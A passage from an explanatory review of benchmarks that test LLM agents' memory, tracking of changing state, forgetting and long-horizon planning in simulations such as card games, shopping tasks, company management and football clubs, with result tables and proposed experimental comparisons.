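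Cheng and colleagues go further and remove one part of memory at a time. Their AgenticSTS harness writes a new message for each decision in the card game Slay the Spire 2 and never appends the transcript of past decisions. The message draws on five sources: fixed instructions, the actions currently allowed, relevant game rules, summaries of earlier games, and strategy guides for that kind of situation. The last two hold lessons from previous games. The agent needs little memory of the current game because the message describes its current state.

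| Condition | Wins in 10 games | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt, no summaries or guides | 3 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no summaries or guides | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and hand-written guides | 6 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and guides filled in from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, hand-written guides and summaries | 6 | 82.1 |

The strategy guides may help, and adding the summaries to them produced no further wins, but ten games per condition are too few to confirm either finding. Chance could easily produce the difference between three and six wins (p ≈ 0.37). Even eight wins against three would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

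The same notes can also help one model and hinder another. Cheng and colleagues took guides and summaries derived from Gemini 3.1 Pro's games and gave them to two other models for five games each. Qwen 3.6 27B's mean score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game with or without the notes. The experiments also do not show that short, selected notes beat a full transcript. Two public agents that keep the transcript lost all ten of their games, but they differ from AgenticSTS in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

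### Finding the right memory

Spreading a task over separate sessions is a more direct way to make memory matter. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks averaging about seven subtasks each. Every subtask has its own session, and information from earlier sessions reaches the agent only through its memory system. In the shopping tasks, an agent might buy a television in one session and a stand that fits it in another. In the travel tasks, people join a group trip one by one, and a newcomer may ask to have dinner with an earlier traveler on the second day, or want a hotel rated at least two levels higher than that traveler's. The web-search tasks exclude any question that an agent could answer in a single interaction.

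The simplest memory system tested puts the whole history back into the prompt. GPT-5-mini solved 16% of tasks this way, averaged over the five task groups. The best retrieval method, which searches the history for passages similar in meaning to the current subtask, reached 20%, while five dedicated memory systems reached only 12% to 14%. Partial progress was much more common than success. In the shopping tasks, the agent with the full history completed 58% of subtasks but only 1% of whole tasks.

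Memory helped most in web search, where the histories were longest, at over 120,000 tokens. GPT-5-mini solved 6% of these tasks with its full history and 28% with a keyword search over it. The travel tasks were too hard to show whether memory helped, since no agent completed any of them. Partial credit helps a little, but not always enough. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), a smaller agent, Qwen3-8B, earned between 2.6% and 4.0% of the partial credit on the travel tasks whichever memory system it used.

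Success also fell as agents moved through the subtasks. He and colleagues suggest that small errors in the agent's picture of the task build up from session to session. That is plausible, but later subtasks in some of these tasks also have more conditions to satisfy, so the fall doesn't measure memory alone. They found some failures in which the agent didn't remember something and others in which it had the information but didn't use it.

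*Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that memory systems often retrieve the wrong information because they look for text that resembles the current request. In one of the MemoryArena shopping tasks, the fourth purchase contained gold, and the next item had to go with everything already bought. One memory system returned only the second purchase. Another returned the agent's search for the fourth but not the item it chose. The agents using these systems both bought a unicorn-themed item, which didn't match. An agent given the full history would at least have had the fourth purchase in its context.

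Their alternative, MAGE, stores the steps that led to the current situation as an ordered path through a tree. It summarizes each completed part of the task and has a language model check the summary and the steps it covers. If the check finds a mistake, the agent returns to an earlier point and starts a new branch, which keeps the faulty steps off the current path. The table gives success rates on MemoryArena with Qwen3.6-27B.

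| Tasks | Full history (%) | Best of six retrieval and memory systems (%) | MAGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 33.3 | 20.7 | 39.3 |
| Group travel | 5.2 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| Web search | 48.4 | 42.1 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 40.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Physics | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

MAGE also used 55% fewer tokens than the full history. Its advantage was largest on the first three kinds of task, which take many more steps than the mathematics and physics problems.

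On web search tasks, retrieval lowered the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, although it had raised that of GPT-5-mini. With its full history, Qwen3.6-27B solved 48% of these tasks, compared with 6% for GPT-5-mini, so it needed much less help. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but a ranking of memory systems obtained with one model may not hold for another.

Some of MAGE's gain probably comes from checking and redoing work rather than from memory. Its success rate on the shopping tasks fell from 39.3% to 32.7% without the check, and to 35.3% without the ability to go back. Both are close to the 33.3% for an agent given only the full history. On the travel tasks, both reduced versions still reached 10.0%, about twice the full-history result, so the way MAGE organizes its memory may help there. Giving the full-history agent the same check and ability to go back would separate the two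 effects.

### Knowing whether a memory still holds

Most facts in the MemoryArena tasks stay true once the agent has learned them, but in EvoLink-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, some facts later change. The agent works through a series of 23 to 32 requests in one continuing workspace. At some point the user explains a standing rule, such as how to grade the evidence in a security report, and later requests depend on the rule without repeating it.

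An amendment then changes some clauses and leaves the others in force. An agent that throws out the whole rule will get the unchanged clauses wrong, an error similar to the state collapse that EvoMem is meant to prevent. A temporary exception applies to one request only. Some streams include a request for a rule that the user hasn't explained yet, to test whether the agent admits it doesn't have one. Typically 19 other requests come between the first explanation of a rule and a request to recall it.

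A second set of streams tests skills, such as data analysis or handling telecom requests. The agent practises on several tasks of one kind and later gets a new one, called a *probe*.

Chen and colleagues ran these streams under three conditions:

- **Reset** clears the workspace and the agent's memory before each request.
- **Frozen** keeps both, but turns off the updates that some harnesses make after finishing a request, such as writing a lesson into memory.
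- **Evolving** keeps both and allows those updates.

In the Frozen condition, files and context from earlier requests still accumulate, so an agent may still see an amendment. The difference between Frozen and Reset measures how much keeping earlier material helps, and the difference between Evolving and Frozen is meant to measure what the updates add. The table gives both differences in points on a 0–100 scale.

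| Model | Harness | Knowledge: keeping material | Knowledge: allowing updates | Skills: keeping material | Skills: allowing updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Hermes | +2.3 | +6.4 | +3.3 | +13.9 |
| | Prime Agent | +9.1 | −6.7 | −3.8 | +14.8 |
| | Adaptive Auto-Harness | +5.1 | +15.6 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| | OpenCode | +5.4 | +2.3 | −1.0 | +6.0 |
| | DeepSeek Harness | +7.6 | +5.0 | +8.6 | +7.7 |
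| GLM-5.3 | Hermes | +4.7 | −2.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| | Prime Agent | +8.4 | −7.9 | −1.9 | +0.9 |
| | Adaptive Auto-Harness | +5.5 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +4.9 |
| | OpenCode | +0.4 | +3.5 | +0.6 | −3.9 |
| | ZCode | +11.6 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Hermes | +5.2 | +0.4 | +8.5 | −6.5 |
| | Prime Agent | +10.6 | +23.0 | +2.1 | −0.6 |
| | Adaptive Auto-Harness | +13.2 | −3.0 | +0.1 | +7.7 |
| | OpenCode | +36.4 | +5.3 | +0.1 | +6.2 |
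| | Codex | +9.8 | −3.3 | −0.4 | +3.5 |

Keeping earlier material raised the knowledge score for all fifteen combinations of model and harness. OpenCode with GPT-6.1 Terra gained the most, rising from 45.3 to 81.7. Keeping the material raised the skills score in nine combinations and lowered it in six, mostly by small amounts. Access to old files evidently helps an agent follow a rule more than write better code.

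The update columns are much harder to interpret. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, three harnesses (OpenCode, DeepSeek Harness and ZCode) had no update mechanism switched on, so Evolving offered them nothing that Frozen didn't. Their scores still differed between the two conditions by −3.9 to +7.7 points. Hermes does have an update mechanism, but it had no recorded changes to its saved lessons with either model. Its skill score with DeepSeek V4 Flash still rose by 13.9 points. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the runs, and some runs used different software versions, so most of the differences in these columns may be unrelated to updates.

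Prime Agent's 23-point gain in knowledge with GPT-6.1 Terra is more convincing, because it did better with updates in 19 of 20 streams. But the gain didn't carry over to the other two models, where its knowledge scores were 6.7 and 7.9 points lower under Evolving.

EvoLink-Bench also separates learning from correcting a mistake during a task. An agent gets feedback after a failed submission and may submit up to three times. Any update happens only after the final submission, so a successful retry shows that the agent can use feedback but not that it will remember the lesson. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 59.7% of task attempts passed on the first submission, and retries added 6.7 percentage points. With GLM-5.3, the figures were 68.5% and 6.0 points. Only about a quarter of the tasks that agents retried eventually passed. In one failure, the agent joined a folder name to a file name without a slash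 between them. It had tested the code only on a folder name that already ended in a slash, so all three submissions contained the same error.

A probe is a later task that tests whether something from the earlier tasks is still useful. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, allowing updates raised Adaptive Auto-Harness's score by 1.2 points over all skill tasks and by 13.3 points on the 30 probes. An overall average can therefore hide a benefit that appears late, though 30 tasks run once are weak evidence of such a benefit here.

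The knowledge scores also combine requests that depend on an amendment or exception with many that don't, so they can't show how often an agent followed an outdated rule. Chen and colleagues suggest more precise experiments. A tester could delete a single newly written memory just before a probe, or keep it stored but prevent the agent from retrieving it. If performance didn't change, that memory wasn't the reason for the agent's success.

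### Working out the present state

An agent can have a complete and accurate history and still not know the current state of its environment. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests this with a small set of files, some of them locked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. The first message lists the locked files. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background process toggles the lock on one file and reports the file's name but not its new state.

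If `alpha.log` starts locked and the process switches it twice, the agent can count the switches to work out that it is locked again. All commands and announcements stay in the prompt, so the agent never has to store or retrieve anything.

The experiments use two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either write out their reasoning before a command or give the command directly. Mouseli and Moayedi found that without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with 15.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning, these rates fell to about 2% and 4%.

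Reasoning could help either because the agent works things out at the current step or because it can reread that reasoning later. To separate these effects, the harness in some runs deleted the agent's reasoning from each turn before the next one, and the low error rates hardly changed. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning at each step lowered the error rate by 20.9 points, and keeping earlier reasoning lowered it by another 0.5, too little to distinguish from zero. Keeping earlier reasoning did help in episodes twice as long, where it cut the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped agents that weren't reasoning at the current step.

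Old notes can cause errors once the state changes. In 75 test cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then the process locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were in the prompt and in only 10 when they weren't. When it reasoned first and had its notes, it still moved the file in 21 cases. In a separate run, numbering the announcements so that the agent could tell new ones from old ones reduced these errors from 26 cases to 13.

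Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether a file was locked. They scored the answers by how often the model gave a locked file a higher probability of being locked than it gave an unlocked one, so guessing would score 0.5. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on files that hadn't changed since the history last stated their condition. It scored 0.28 on files that had switched an odd number of times, so it tended to give the outdated answer for those. Reasoning raised this to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on switched files with or without reasoning, even though reasoning made its actions much safer, so direct questions can miss an improvement in the agent's actions.

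A model can also answer questions about the rules correctly and still take a forbidden action. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 forbidden attempts on log files. In 106 of them, the history clearly showed that the file was locked and nothing had changed since, yet the model answers questions about such files almost perfectly. On saved histories, an accurate table of the current locks lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate per attempt from 49% to 32%, while its own reasoning lowered it to 6%. Even with the table, the model sometimes moved a file listed as locked. Reasoning therefore seems to help it apply the rule as well as work out which files are locked.

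The experiment tested small models from one developer on a very simple task, so its error rates are weak evidence about current frontier agents. Still, it shows that an agent can act on outdated information even when it has everything needed to correct that information. A larger memory would not have helped, because the agent already had the whole history.

### Forgetting without memory

In machine learning, *backward transfer* is the change in a system's performance on earlier tasks as it moves on to later stages. A negative value is usually called forgetting. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) found negative values in agents that carried nothing from one stage to the next, so forgetting could not explain them.

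The 802 tasks came from two existing tests, one of office work (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and one of varied software tasks (Agents' Last Exam). The harness grew from stage to stage as tools, written skills or specialist helper agents were added, starting with the most widely needed. Nothing was removed and the tasks did not change, so everything an early task required was still available later. In the main evaluation, a new agent with no notes or history attempted the old and new tasks at every stage.

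Performance on earlier tasks still fell in some of these evaluations. Ke and colleagues give examples of drops of 12.1% when tools were added, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helper agents. These evidently use a different measure from backward transfer, since the website for Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* lists the largest backward transfer as −34.7%, for helper agents on Agents' Last Exam. The percentages for helper agents are also based on very few successes, because agents passed only about 5% of the 63 tasks in that part of the test, or roughly three. If backward transfer counts passes, losing one of those three would produce a fall of a third.

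The likely causes differ among the three additions. A larger set of tools gives the agent more actions to choose from. Adding helper agents requires a lead agent with no tools of its own to decide which specialists to use and coordinate their work. Skills had little effect on the overall pass rate, perhaps because the agent has to look them up, and agents based on GPT-5 hardly ever did.

Extra tools can be useful overall, even though performance on some earlier tasks declines as more are added. On the office tasks, agents passed 30.2% with the full set of tools and 26.0% with only the tools listed as necessary for each task, but they used nearly three times as many tokens with the full set.

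Letting agents learn between stages sometimes reversed the fall, but it could hurt performance on new tasks. Ke and colleagues tried GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions in response to feedback. As the set of tools grew, GEPA improved performance on earlier tasks, but its measure for newly introduced tasks on Agents' Last Exam was −28.5%. Testing only backward transfer, the effect on earlier tasks, would have missed this problem.

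To distinguish this kind of decline from a loss of memory, a tester can run a fresh agent on the earlier tasks twice, once with the original harness and once with the enlarged one. Suppose the fresh agent solves 80% of the tasks with the original harness and 65% with the enlarged one, while an agent that has worked through the whole chain solves 60%. The larger harness would then account for 15 of the 20 percentage points lost, and only the other five could be due to forgetting or other effects of working through the chain.

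## Testing whether an agent plans for later stages

An agent that plans ahead usually gives up something in an early stage because it foresees later rules under which it will gain more. In the depot task, this means shipping two units in stage 2 instead of four, so that more are left to ship at the higher prices in stage 3.

An agent that holds units back may be planning for stage 3, or it may keep four units in reserve at every opportunity, which is a good habit if prices tend to rise. An agent can also get a decent final score without planning, if it ships four units and then reacts quickly in stage 3 to get the best price for the two it has left. Saving units can count as planning only if something in stage 2 indicates what stage 3 will pay; otherwise, the agent is only being cautious.

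### Changing only the news about the later stage

To separate planning from habit, a tester can save the run just before the early decision and resume it in two copies, much as Ye did with hidden tool changes. Stage 2 is identical in both copies, and only the news about stage 3 differs. In one copy the agent learns that the better route will pay 5 points per unit in stage 3, and in the other that it will pay only 1. (In the original task the agent knows the stage 3 prices from the start, so the tester would have to withhold them until this point.)

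| How the agent decides in stage 2 | Units kept, stage 3 pays 5 | Units kept, stage 3 pays 1 | Points from stage 2 on, stage 3 pays 5 | Points from stage 2 on, stage 3 pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from the news | 4 | 2 | 26 | 14 |
| Always keeps four | 4 | 4 | 26 | 10 |
| Ships as many as it can, then makes the best of stage 3 | 2 | 2 | 22 | 14 |

A tester who ran only the first copy could not tell the planner from the habitual saver, since both earn 26 points. The useful measure is how many more units an agent keeps in one copy than in the other, which is 2 for the planner and 0 for the other agents.

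Giving the two copies opposite news about stage 3 means that they have different right answers. Including the news in only one copy would be simpler, but the result would be harder to interpret. An agent that knows nothing about stage 3 may sensibly keep a reserve, so a good planner could make the same choice in both copies.

An agent could still pass by reacting to the wording, if any mention of high prices makes it save. A third copy would catch this if stage 3 paid 5 points per unit but had room for only two units. The agent should then keep two, for 22 points, because keeping four would earn only 16. An agent that keeps four has reacted to the price and overlooked the limit.

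An agent that makes the same choice in every copy of the task may have forgotten the news, which would be a failure of memory rather than planning. The tester can rule this out by repeating the news just before the agent chooses. Because agents vary from run to run, the tester needs to compare averages over many runs.

The experiments below don't include this comparison. Most of them measure how well an agent does by the end of a long simulation, and planning is only one of several ways to do well.

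### Preparing for a downturn

EnterpriseArena, the finance simulation in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, seems closest to a sequence of stages that an agent has to prepare for. The agent manages the finances of a consumer lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. If the cash balance falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. The economy moves through expansion, neutral periods and recession on a fixed path taken from anonymized historical data. The agent can look up past conditions but not future ones.

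Each month the agent can take only one action. It can request funding, pass, or close the books, which gives it an accurate account of the company's finances. A funding request may fail, and a successful one brings in 70% to 100% of the requested amount after one to six months, so an agent that waits until it needs the money often asks too late. Loans are easier to get than equity, but the company has to pay interest on them.

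The revised version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* covers 23 models in four agent frameworks, and only 15.4% of trials survived all 132 months. The original version covers eleven models and describes how some of them behaved. The human figures are averages for two finance professionals.

| Player | Runs that survived (%) | Months spent closing the books (%) | Months spent requesting funding (%) | Money raised ($ million) | Peak cash ($ million) |
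|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100 | 94.3 | 3.4 | 207.1 | 181.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 | 28.1 | 13.5 | 92.4 | 100.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 61.9 | 54.2 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 25.9 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 38.9 |

The last two columns partly reflect survival, since a company that lasts longer has more time to raise money. GPT-5.4 raised almost nothing, yet its company's cash peaked at nearly $39 million. The company evidently does well on its own while conditions are good, so an agent that neglects it gets little warning.

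Poor information hurt both the timing of the agents' decisions and the amount of money they raised. GPT-5.4 gathered information in the first month, relied on it as it grew stale, and stopped managing the company after month 27. Qwen3.5-397B was much more active but did little better. It ran many forecasts but never closed the books, so it never checked its optimistic plan against the company's actual finances. It asked for funding only when the cash had nearly run out.

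The human experts built up more than $150 million in the first 20 months, which *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* interprets as anticipating the downturn. They could not have predicted it in detail, because the market reports covered only the past. They presumably knew from experience that good conditions don't last and that it is wise to raise money while it is easy to get. This is sound management, but closer to a habit of saving than to a plan for a particular change. Qwen3.5-9B may have survived in a similar way. It kept requesting money throughout, although only 24% of its requests succeeded. The downturn also comes at the same point in every run, so an agent that always raised money in the first two years would appear to have anticipated it.

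### A startup and a football club

Conditions change during a run in EnterpriseArena, but some other management simulations keep the rules fixed and delay the effects of early choices. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated startup to run for one year with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent earns money by accepting contracts and assigning employees to finish them before a deadline. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward. Each completed contract makes the assigned employees more productive but raises their salaries by 1%, so the payroll keeps growing.

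The agent prepares for later stages mainly by earning clients' trust. Completing work for one client gradually reduces the work that client's later contracts require, by up to half, and gives access to better ones, but it slightly lowers other clients' trust. About a third of clients are traps that offer competitive rewards but at least triple the work once the agent accepts a contract. The agent has to recognize these clients from its own failures and write down their names, because it sees only its notes and the last 20 turns of its history.

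Each of twelve models ran the company three times. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Two more models made a profit on average, and the other seven lost money. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early, and their lead was visible after about 60 days. Trap clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. These results date from April 2026, before the release of the strongest models in the two simulations described next.

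Some agents made good plans but didn't follow them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to handle one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn without inspecting them. It averaged seven open contracts and finished with $103,000. Grok 4.20 noted that it had only a month's money left but hardly changed its behavior. With six days' money left, it accepted a contract from a client whose contracts had always failed.

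Sonnet's mistake may have had another cause. The standard instructions told every agent to run several contracts at once when possible, though they also warned that employees would then split their time. Sonnet's notes conflicted with the instruction to run several contracts, and it followed the instruction.

He, Jain and colleagues call the use of notes the strongest predictor of success. But Sonnet wrote notes more often than GLM-5, which earned almost twelve times as much, so the content of the notes and whether the agent acts on them must matter too. Concentrating on a few clients isn't clear evidence of planning either, because an agent that just goes back to whoever paid it last time will build trust without considering later contracts.

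*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the horizon to 20 simulated years. The agent runs a football club, first choosing players from the same pool and with the same 100-million budget as its 15 rivals. It then trades players, negotiates contracts and invests in facilities and young players. A run has roughly 340 to 400 decision points, and each begins with a fresh conversation, so the agent can keep a plan only by writing it in its notebook. The board can fire the agent for poor results or poor finances. The final score combines trophies, growth in the club's net worth and the value of its squad, with large cash holdings counted at less than face value.

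All fifteen models completed all 20 years in each of three differently seeded worlds.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Script that can see players' true ability and rivals' prices | 95.5 |
| claude-fable-5 | 90.9 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 88.5 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 86.7 |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 75.0 |
| Best of six human beginners (one run) | 74.6 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 36.9 |
| Script with sensible fixed rules | 17.1 |

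A shorter test would have ranked the agents differently. In one of the three worlds, the ranking at year 5 had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking. Deepseek-v4-pro led at both year 5 and year 10 but finished twelfth.

Two of FM-Bench's measures concern events an agent can foresee. One is when a player's contract expires. claude-fable-5 typically opened renewal talks 18 months before expiry and left 4% of renewals to the last six months, while claude-opus-4.8 typically opened them at 10 months and left 20%. Models that renewed earlier tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.45), but with fifteen models this could be chance (p ≈ 0.09). Early renewal could also come from a fixed rule rather than planning. One of the human players, for example, signed every contract for the maximum length.

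The other event is the end of the run. A new facility takes years to pay for itself, so building one in year 19 makes little sense. Wang, Gao and colleagues compared how often models invested in facilities and youth development in years 2 to 16 and in years 17 to 20. claude-fable-5 dropped from 2.4 investments per season to 0.8, whereas gemini-3.5-flash rose from 2.4 to 3.3. Cutting back more was associated with a higher score (a correlation of −0.58).

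A drop in investment near the end is better evidence of planning than a final score, because an agent that always invests, or never does, would show no such drop. It still isn't conclusive, because a club in year 18 is usually richer than in year 5 and may already have most of the facilities it needs. Investment could therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the approaching end.

As in YC-Bench, writing a good plan was not enough. In a version where all the agents competed in one league, claude-opus-4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19 it wrote that its cash reserves counted for less in the score and should go into young players. It still finished with about 2,100 million unspent.

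Many failures in such simulations have little to do with planning ahead. FM-Bench agents typically made 30 offers for every player they signed, while the script with access to the hidden prices needed one. *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) separated some of the influences on performance in another football simulation by varying how much of the club the agent controlled. The points total rose from 46.1 to 58.1 when the agent also handled recruitment, and fell to 46.8 when it took over full management. Changing the harness also shifted standardized results by up to 0.48 for one pair of related models. An agent that does badly as a full manager may therefore be failing because it has too many decisions to make, even if it can plan well in a narrower role.

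### Delayed results in a changing market

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) combines delayed results with changing conditions. An agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. Spending reduces cash at once, but the resulting revenue or improvement in reputation may take weeks to arrive. Customers' tastes drift, the economy moves through cycles, and competitors raise the quality that customers expect. The agent has to infer customers' satisfaction from sales records, cancellations and social media.

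Each of 16 models ran the company three times. The table shows some of the results from the July 2026 version.

| Player | Runs that went bankrupt | Final cash in the best run ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | 12.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | 11.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 2.40 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.03 |
| Script with fixed rules | not reported | 15.76 |

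Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Some of them look better in their best run than they did overall. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt but lost most of its money in every run.

The script uses no language model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. It still beat every agent, so a very good result in CEO-BENCH doesn't require planning during the run. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen, Narasimhan and Liu chose the script's settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, and the agents had no such trial runs.

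A more direct test of foresight had the agents predict every week how much cash they would have four weeks later. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. However, an agent can forecast constantly without preparing for anything, as Qwen3.5-397B did in EnterpriseArena, though forecasting well is surely useful for planning. Counting how often an agent wrote the word "if" in its notes is an even weaker measure, because it doesn't capture what the agent did when the condition came true.

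Claude Fable 5's best run provides a better example. On day 469, the model wrote a program that projected its cash to the end of the simulation under several rates of customer loss. In the program, weekly spending on operations fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. Like the investment cuts in FM-Bench, this shows that the agent considered how much time was left.

Conditions that keep changing make the simulation harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally did better as Chen, Narasimhan and Liu weakened the competitors, and much better when they removed the competitors entirely. But a competitor also makes customers harder to please at every moment, so these tests don't show how much of the difficulty came from having to plan for changes.

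### Planning when the rules stay fixed

An agent may fail to prepare for a later stage because it can't work out a good plan, even when it knows every rule. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning without any rule changes. In 120 travel tasks, the agent writes a minute-by-minute itinerary for a trip of up to a week. In 120 shopping tasks, it fills a cart at the lowest total price, which may require choosing a more expensive item to qualify for a coupon.

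The constraints hold throughout the task. The user states some of them, and the agent can look up the others, such as opening hours and the number of seats left on a flight, before it commits to anything. The task is difficult because the choices depend on one another. A longer museum visit can make the traveller miss a train, and an expensive dinner on the first day uses up money needed on the second. The designers adjusted the data so that each task has exactly one best solution.

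In January 2026, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort did best, with 35.0% of its itineraries and 54.2% of its shopping carts completely correct. Its average travel score with partial credit was 85.8%, but a single error, such as a closed museum or a missed train, made an itinerary count as incorrect. Models did better when allowed to reason before answering. Averaged over both kinds of task, Claude 4.5 Opus rose from 26.3% to 33.9% and Qwen3-Max from 12.8% to 28.7%.

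Zhang and colleagues also examined 140 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Opus. The most common errors were failures to fit the parts into a consistent whole. There were 101 such errors in the travel tasks and 52 in the shopping tasks, and one attempt could contain several. The agents also did worse on longer trips, but this decline doesn't measure planning alone, because longer trips require agents to look up more facts as well as coordinate more choices.

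DeepPlanning is a useful comparison for a chain of stages because nothing in it changes and a mistake in the draft does no harm until the agent submits it. A tester could do the same in the depot by giving the agent all the prices and asking for a complete shipping plan before the first stage. If the agent can't write a plan worth 38 points, it has trouble with the calculation. If it writes one but still ships four units in stage 2, it has trouble carrying out the plan.

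### Remembering to act later

To carry out a plan, an agent has to remember to act at the right moment, which psychologists call *prospective memory*. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week, in which people go through an imaginary week while remembering errands. PM-Bench has 80 steps spread over seven days. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee or making toast, and decides whether any of its errands are due.

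Some errands are due at a set time, such as taking medicine at 21:00. Others depend on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The agent must check a clock, an email inbox or one of nine other sources to notice some of these cues. A few errands carry over to a later day, and the user cancels or changes others. The menu of possible actions also includes false errands, so an agent can't do well by choosing everything.

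The score, *F1*, penalizes both missed errands and actions at the wrong time:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the errands the agent performed when they were due, FP the actions it took when they weren't due, and FN the due errands it missed. An agent that performs 60 of 80 due errands and takes 20 wrong actions gets 120 / (120 + 20 + 20), or 75%.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models with several kinds of help. The F1 scores are averages over the models, while the wrong actions and checks are totals.

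| Help given to the agent | F1 (%) | Wrong actions | Errands carried to a later day (% performed) | Checks of the clock and other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 199 | 44.6 | 106 |
| Its own to-do list | 62.8 | 134 | 37.5 | 118 |
| Reminders it can switch on | 65.1 | 178 | 50.0 | 130 |
| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 489 | 35.7 | 203 |
| Three helper agents | 45.2 | 273 | 10.7 | 1,661 |

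Frequent reminders led agents to act at the wrong time much more often, and the helper agents checked constantly without performing more errands. The optional reminders lead only because of one small model, Qwen3-8B, which went from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the to-do list scores slightly higher than the optional reminders, at 65.0% to 64.1%. The figures for errands carried to a later day are also uncertain because the week contains only seven of them.

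GPT-5.4 with optional reminders had the best individual result, 79.1%, but GPT-5.3-Codex reached 78.9% without help. Agents did worst on errands whose cue they had to look for somewhere other than the clock. They performed at most 17% of these, whatever help they were given.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported better results from a memory system designed for this purpose. The system keeps a list of unfinished intentions with the conditions for acting on each. For example, if a user wants some slides shared once they are approved, the agent waits when a message about revisions arrives. When the approval arrives, the agent sends the slides and the system removes the intention from the list. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 rose from 52% to 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 46% to 73%. Sonnet also took fewer wrong actions, so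 its gain didn't come just from acting more often. However, the best of the other memory systems tested brought Sonnet to 73%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on this particular design. The new system can also store lessons from the scores of earlier episodes, which may account for some of its advantage.

PM-Bench isolates an agent's ability to remember to act later quite well. Because it mixes cues with false errands, an agent can't score well by always acting or always waiting. But the user tells the agent what to do later, and the agent never has to give anything up to do it. An agent could do every PM-Bench errand on time and still ship four units in stage 2 of the depot task, because nobody had told it to keep them.

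### Adding the missing comparison

None of the management simulations isolates planning, though FM-Bench's count of late investments comes close. They could all do so with fairly small changes. For each simulation, the table lists an early choice that a tester could compare and the piece of news to vary.

| Simulation | Early choice to compare | News to vary |
|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena | Money raised in the first 40 months | Whether analysts forecast a downturn or continued growth |
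| YC-Bench | Share of early contracts from one client | Whether clients will keep their trust in the company or lose it halfway through the year |
| FM-Bench | Facilities started in years 17 to 20 | Whether the run ends after year 20 or year 30 |
| CEO-BENCH | Research spending in the first 50 days | Whether the run lasts 50 days or 500 |

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu ran CEO-BENCH for both 500 days and 50 days, but they compared only the final cash. No model finished the 50-day version with more than $1 million. An agent that plans should spend less on slow research in a 50-day run than in the first 50 days of a 500-day run, and the run records could show whether any did.

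Changing the length of the run tests only whether the agent considers how much time is left. The forecast in EnterpriseArena and the loss of trust in YC-Bench would also test whether the agent can work out how a coming change affects what it should do now.

These comparisons would also cost much less than complete runs. Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-BENCH cost $265 in model fees, so repeating a full simulation dozens of times is expensive. A tester who needs only the early choices can stop each run before the later stage begins, as long as the agent expects that stage to happen, and spend the savings on more runs.

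## Scoring a chain of stages

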